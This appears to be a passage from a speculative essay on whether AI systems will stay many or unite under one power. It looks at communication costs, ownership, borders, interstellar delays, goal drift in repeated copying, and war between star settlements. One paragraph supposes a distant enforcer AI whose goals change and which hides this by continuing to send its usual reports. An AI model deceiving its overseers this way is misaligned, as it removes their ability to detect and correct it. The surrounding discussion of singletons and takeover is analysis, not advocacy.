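For example, suppose trade takes 20 messages and $10 of checking, while one AI takes 100 messages and $4 of supervision. At 10 cents a message, trade costs $12 and one AI costs $14, so trade is cheaper. At one cent a message, trade costs $10.20 and one AI costs $5. Cheaper communication favours one AI in this example, but if we swap the two sets of numbers, it favours trade.

When sending messages takes almost no resources, the result depends on whether a or b is smaller. Trade works best when the buyer can describe the job exactly and check the result easily. It works badly for open-ended research, where nobody can specify a good result in advance. One AI might do better at such work if its copies really shared a goal, since they wouldn't have to protect themselves against each other. But AIs that could inspect each other's code or internal states might be able to trade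 with much less checking than people need.

There is some historical evidence that better communication leads to larger units. Telephones and the internet made it easier to hire outsiders, but they also helped large companies to grow. Bostrom points to a longer trend, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations, and thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. He adds that surveillance technology could help one to form, while wider use of cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to create. Communication improved during this trend, and settling Mars would partly reverse that improvement, but empires in the age of sail survived despite long communication delays.

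Delay makes both long-distance management and long-distance trade less attractive, because someone has to wait for each message. If a Martian AI found it slow to consult Earth, it would also find it slow to negotiate with Earth. Each place would therefore probably do more for itself, which would make independence easier, but one owner could still own both places.

When communication is very easy, it may be hard to tell one large AI from many closely connected ones. A liver cell gets almost everything it needs from other cells and can't live without them. A thousand specialised AIs could come to depend on each other in the same way. They would count as separate powers under the test of independence only if some of them could leave and survive.

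### Pooled training helps large owners as well as small ones

Training one model across distant sites is a practical example of easier coordination. It lets small owners combine their chips, which should lead to more independent developers. It also lets a large company use all its data centres together, which should strengthen it.

Suppose a company has ten equal data centres, and 100 small owners each have a hundredth as many chips as one centre. If every model has to be trained in one place, the company's largest run can be 100 times as large as a small owner's. If distant sites can train together, the company can use all ten centres, while the small owners can pool enough chips to match one. The company's advantage then falls from 100 times to 10. But if only five small owners join the pool, its advantage rises to 200 times. In this example, the company's advantage shrinks only if the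 number of small owners in the pool exceeds the number of data centres the company has.

The internet training runs described earlier are still far smaller than the largest companies' runs, so the method currently helps large owners more. It could still increase the number of capable AIs, even if none of them matched the leader. Each member of a pool might keep a copy of the finished model, and members could then use their copies against each other. If the pool were designed so that no member ever held all the weights, the members would have to keep cooperating to use the model.

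### How owners and borders divide AIs

So far, ownership has separated AI systems more than distance has. In northern Virginia, rival companies run data centres within a few kilometres of each other. A message could travel through five kilometres of fibre and back in about 50 microseconds, yet the companies don't share their models' weights or their customers' records. A single company's data centres in Frankfurt and Singapore can share both, although the round trip between them takes 4,000 times as long.

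The argument from ownership also avoids the weakest steps in the argument from distance. Owners can give two AIs conflicting goals on the first day, so the AIs' goals don't have to diverge over many years. The owners already have money, property and courts to protect them, so the AIs don't have to win control of resources.

Wei Dai argues that copies of an AI with the same values would have enormous economies of scale. Ngo replies that if one AGI controlled everything and followed one person's wishes, that person would be a dictator, and it would be hard to persuade other people to accept that arrangement. They would also want to know whether the AGI could be trusted. Ngo doubts that competition would be fierce enough to force them to accept it, since AGIs that did what people wanted would make everyone much richer. Military competition might be an exception. Ngo doesn't test these brief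 objections, but they describe a barrier that faster cables wouldn't remove.

National borders can divide even one company's systems. The European Union restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protections it considers too weak, and China requires security reviews before companies can export some kinds of data. Since 2022, the United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China, though it has revised the limits several times. Rules like these can leave two sites with different data and hardware, even if the link between them is good. If a company also trains its models on the local data, the models may learn different things, as they might on separate planets.

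Laws and ownership can change, unlike the speed of light. Companies merge, governments make treaties, and a conqueror can ignore existing laws and property rights. These therefore keep AIs separate only while someone is able and willing to enforce them. AI could end that separation if it allowed one company or government to overpower the rest. So separate ownership explains why there are many AIs today better than it predicts whether there will be many in a century.

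Present law would also extend national divisions into space. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country can claim territory on Mars, but each keeps jurisdiction over the launched objects it has registered. An American data centre and a Chinese one could stand side by side on Mars and exchange signals in microseconds, while each was under the jurisdiction of a government up to 22 light-minutes away.

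## What changes between the stars?

Mars is never much more than 22 light-minutes from the governments on Earth that would have jurisdiction over its data centres. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.24 light years away, so sending a question there and getting an answer would take about 8.5 years, roughly 100,000 times the longest round trip to Mars. For an AI that thought 600 times as fast as a person, the wait would be like 5,000 years of human experience.

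### Which decisions can wait that long?

Twenty offers and replies, which take a little over eight hours between Earth and Mars, would take 170 years between Earth and Proxima. Under the model of command and discretion, Earth could direct little. The table assumes, as before, that the agents on the spot have a relative error of 20%.

| Distance | Round trip | Earth does better only on matters that change over more than |
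|---|---|---|
| Nearest star, 4.24 light years | 8.5 years | 76 years |
| 100 light years | 200 years | 1,800 years |
| Across the Milky Way, 100,000 light years | 200,000 years | 1.8 million years |
| Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years | 5 million years | 45 million years |

The round trips are physics. The last column also depends on the model and the assumed error.

A few joint decisions remain possible. If Earth and a settlement at Proxima both want to colonise a third star, and the flight will take 60 years, they can wait 8.5 years for a message and its reply to decide who goes. But the settlement can't ask Earth how to handle one of Proxima's frequent flares. Nearly everything that happens there will be over before Earth hears of it, so the two can share only what they agreed on before the settlement's ship left Earth, plus slow revisions.

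A ship can carry a great deal of information. Olson (2022) notes in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* that DNA storage can already hold hundreds of petabytes per gram, while common estimates put the information in a human brain at hundreds of terabytes. One gram could therefore hold about a thousand brains' worth of data. The settlers could bring a constitution, plans for millions of situations and working copies of the AIs that govern Earth, then ask those copies what Earth would want.

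The copies would know only what Earth knew at departure, while Earth's leaders would keep changing. The two sides could freeze their goals, so that the copies stay accurate, or they could keep revising their goals and stay close enough to keep each other informed. Freezing the goals works at any distance, but it also preserves any mistakes in them.

### A rebel 8.5 years away

Suppose the settlement rebels and doubles its strength every year. By the growth model used for Mars, it becomes

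2^8.5 ≈ 360

times as strong before any answer can arrive from Earth. A rebel that began with a thousandth of Earth's strength would have more than a third of it by then, and would draw level after about ten years if Earth's own strength stayed the same.

If Earth has to send a force to Proxima at a tenth of the speed of light, the force arrives about 47 years after the rebellion starts. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts and the Sun's output at 4 × 10²⁶ watts. A settlement that started at humanity's level and doubled its power use every year would need the whole output of a star like the Sun by year 45, so it would reach the limit of its growth before the force arrived.

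Physics sets the delay, but yearly doubling is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the settlement grew by 3% a year, it would be only 29% stronger when Earth's answer arrived and about four times as strong when the force arrived. At that rate, Earth might still win the war.

An enforcer that travelled with the settlers could act at once, as on Mars, but at this distance Earth could hardly supervise it. If the enforcer's goals changed, the first sign on Earth might be the absence of an expected signal 4.24 years later. The enforcer could also hide the change by continuing to send the usual reports.

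### Distance as the last protection of independence

Some people see this weakness as a safeguard. They expect that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite any mind within its reach, so a mind is independent only to the extent that others can't alter it at will. Laws and technical barriers might protect that independence for a while, but distance would protect it even if both failed. On this view, the solar system is far too small to provide this protection, since human empires held together despite much longer communication delays. A settlement that could exchange messages with the centre only once in a million years would be very independent, and one the centre could never reach again would be completely independent.

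However, if the founders could give a settlement goals that never changed, it would go on serving their purposes even after all contact ended. Its history would still differ from theirs, because it would meet different events and learn different things. Of the five kinds of unity, the founders and the settlement would share a goal but none of the other kinds that depend on communication.

An AI in another star system is too far away for others to correct its mistakes. If its goals stay in place only because somebody keeps checking and adjusting them, they will drift once the AI is out of reach. So whether AIs in different star systems remain united depends mainly on whether their goals can stay the same for a very long time without outside correction.

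### Copying a goal a million times

Hardware wears out, so an AI that lasts must be copied again and again. Suppose each copying preserves the goal with probability 0.999999, and the failures are independent. After a million copyings, the share of lineages that still have the goal is

0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 37%.

Founding new settlements would require few of these copyings. A chain of 10,000 settlements could cross the Milky Way in steps of 10 light years, and 99% of such chains would keep the goal. The other 1% could still leave AIs with changed goals in control of hundreds of millions of stars. Routine maintenance matters more, because a settlement that replaced its hardware every ten years would make a million copyings in 10 million years. That is less time than it would take to reach the nearest galaxies outside our own group at half the speed of light.

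Redundancy changes the result dramatically. Suppose each settlement keeps three copies and restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. The goal is now lost only if at least two copies fail in the same round, which has a probability of about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹².

After a million rounds, only about three lineages in a million have lost the goal. More copies or stronger error-correcting codes could reduce that loss further. These methods are well understood for random damage to digital files.

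Voting among three copies works only if the copies fail independently. If a shared software fault changes all three in the same way once in 10 million rounds, nearly 10% of lineages lose the goal over a million rounds, however carefully they vote. A rival that gained control of the copying system could do the same damage deliberately.

Keeping the file intact may also not be enough to keep the goal. The text of a constitution that protects "people" could stay the same while AIs came to disagree about whether an edited copy of a mind counts as a person. Those who think goals can last for millions or billions of years suggest that a civilisation could store the original AI, wake it whenever a new question arose, and let it judge how to apply the old goal and whether to approve each successor. The stored AI wouldn't grow old or die, and generational change is a large part of why human institutions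 lose their original purpose.

This seems possible in principle, but nobody has done anything like it. A judge woken after a million years might not understand the question, and whoever explained it could influence the verdict. The essay *Weak point in “most important century”* lists the claim that AI could make societies stable for billions of years among the weakest parts of its author's own case, and calls the main argument for it "pretty hand-wavy".

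Genetic information can survive copying for over a billion years. Histone H4, a protein that helps pack DNA, differs between peas and cows in only 2 of its 102 amino acids. The protein has changed so little because most alterations harm the organism, so natural selection removes them. But selection would not remove an altered goal in this way if the AI that holds it is just as good at surviving.

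### Would the fastest settlers be the ones that changed?

Selection could even favour the altered goals. Suppose a careful lineage spends ten years checking the goals of each new colony's AI before launch, and a careless one does not. Both take 100 years to build a ship and 100 years to fly 10 light years. Over 50,000 light years, each makes 5,000 steps. The careless lineage takes a million years and the careful one 1.05 million, so the careless lineage reaches the far stars 50,000 years earlier and can claim them.

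A small advantage can also make a rare change common. If one lineage in a million has changed, and the changed lineages establish 1% more settlements per generation than the unchanged ones, they become equally numerous after about 1,400 generations, as long as all lineages still have empty space to expand into.

Defenders of stable goals reply that a patient AI can copy whatever strategy expands fastest and pursue its real goal later. A lineage that wanted to build monuments could settle every star first and build afterwards. But it would still have to check that its successors keep that goal, while an AI content with any successor could skip the checks. The time spent on checks matters less on longer journeys. In the example, ten years of checks add 5% to each step between stars, but less than one part in a million to a 12-million-year flight between galaxies. Selection for AIs that skip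 the checks should therefore be much weaker between galaxies than within one.

Selection also favors some reasons for expanding over others. Olson considers Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet but collects resources from elsewhere to protect it. Such an AI would have no reason to settle galaxies so distant that nothing could ever come back from them. Expansion would continue past that point if each settlement wanted the next galaxy for its own reasons, whether or not those reasons had changed along the way. The most distant settlements would then belong to AIs that were willing to expand without any benefit to the home planet.

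All of this is conjecture. The arithmetic of selection is sound, but no one knows how often an advanced AI's goals would change or whether the changed goals would spread faster. If copying were perfect, selection would have no variation to act on.

### Is defence easier than attack?

Settlements that stop sharing goals might fight. The usual argument is that they would be safe from each other, partly because an attacker's information is old. A gunner near the Sun sees a habitat at Proxima where it was 4.24 years ago, and a laser pulse takes another 4.24 years to arrive. If the habitat accelerates steadily at a millionth of Earth's gravity during those 8.48 years, it will be about 350 million kilometres from where the gunner expected. The defender also has a whole star's resources nearby, while an invader has to bring everything or build it on arrival.

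The defender's advantage may not hold at every distance. Around a single planet, weapons arrive before anyone can dodge. Between planets, months of flight help the defender. Between stars, a civilisation with very fast ships might again find its neighbours easy to reach, but flights between galaxies would still be too long for most wars to make sense.

Planets, unlike habitats, can't move out of the way of an incoming object. A one-tonne object moving at a fifth of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 440 million tonnes of TNT, roughly nine times the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If someone launched it from the solar system at Proxima's planets, light from the launch would arrive 17 years before the object. At 99% of the speed of light, that warning would shrink to 16 days. Ord describes the same effect for expanding civilisations, which would be much closer than they looked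 when others first saw them coming.

The philosopher Émile Torres and the political scientist Daniel Deudney have both argued that settling space would make war more likely. Torres expects the inhabitants of scattered settlements to become very different kinds of beings, with no government able to police them all, so each settlement could strike first out of fear. Deudney points out that the ability to steer asteroids away from planets could also be used to steer them into planets.

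These objections are stronger against the claim that distance brings peace than against the claim that it protects independence, because destroying a settlement is much easier than ruling it. A centre could threaten to wreck a disobedient colony's planet, but that threat is less useful against a colony spread over thousands of moving habitats. The travel times and energies here are based on physics, but which side would win a war, and whether anyone would want one, is guesswork.

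### Where contact ends for good

Signals between stars in the Milky Way are delayed but can always arrive, because gravity holds the galaxy together. Over much larger distances, space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so a signal sent now will never reach a galaxy that is far enough away. Ord calculates that the limit is now 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5% of those we can observe, and about three more pass beyond it every year. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in pictures like the Hubble Deep Field, a space-telescope image of very distant galaxies, are already beyond the limit.

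Olson works out how much conversation is possible before contact ends. He treats the limit, which he puts at 16.6 billion light years, as a budget. All distances are as they stand today, leaving out later expansion. A ship that travels a distance R at a fraction v of the speed of light uses up R/v of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Each later message between the colony and home uses another R. If they can exchange n messages in turn, then

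R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light years.

Ships that kept spreading outwards at half the speed of light could eventually settle galaxies up to 8.3 billion light years away, but only colonies within about 5.5 billion light years could ever send a message home. That region is (5.5/8.3)³, or about 30%, of the settled volume, so colonies in the other 70% could never make contact. The share that can't send a message home is about half at 26% of the speed of light, and rises to seven eighths as the ships' speed approaches that of light.

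Nearby galaxies have far more time to communicate. Olson estimates that a colony in NGC 300, about 6 million light years away, could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way, and one in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light years away, could exchange about 70. But each early message to or from NGC 300 takes 6 million years, and later ones take longer as the distance grows.

Ord calculates that the last galaxies outside our Local Group will be out of reach in about 150 billion years. Two earlier estimates are 100 billion and 175 billion. The Local Group is a cluster of about 55 galaxies, including the Milky Way and Andromeda, held together by gravity. Other groups will become isolated at around the same time. From then on, no group can help, attack or correct another, and a disaster in one can't spread to the rest. Ord therefore argues that civilisations would need to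 set their outposts on a good course while they could still reach them. He also says values could drift so far that we might say new civilisations had replaced the original.

Permanent separation guarantees many independent powers only on this largest scale. The Local Group alone contains hundreds of billions of stars, and cosmic expansion will never cut them off from one another while they remain bound to it. Whether they have one ruler or many will depend on delay, enforcement and the stability of goals.

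Ord's figures for the largest limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density, but recent observations have put that in doubt. *ΛCDM* (2025), a paper on the future of the standard cosmological model, reports that combined data from DESI, a survey of more than 20 million galaxies, and other observations give "3σ to 4σ" evidence that dark energy varies. Chance alone would produce a result that strong between about 1 time in 400 and 1 in 16,000. That is suggestive, but below the standard physicists usually demand for a discovery. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues fitted one specific model to such data in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (2025). In that model, the data favoured, with 93.8% preference, a future in which dark energy turns negative and the universe may eventually collapse.

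If the acceleration of the universe's expansion fades, distant regions may stay within reach for much longer than Ord calculates, or may never lose contact. Ord accepts that a different kind of dark energy could greatly change the limits, though a modest difference that kept the expansion accelerating would leave them roughly the same.
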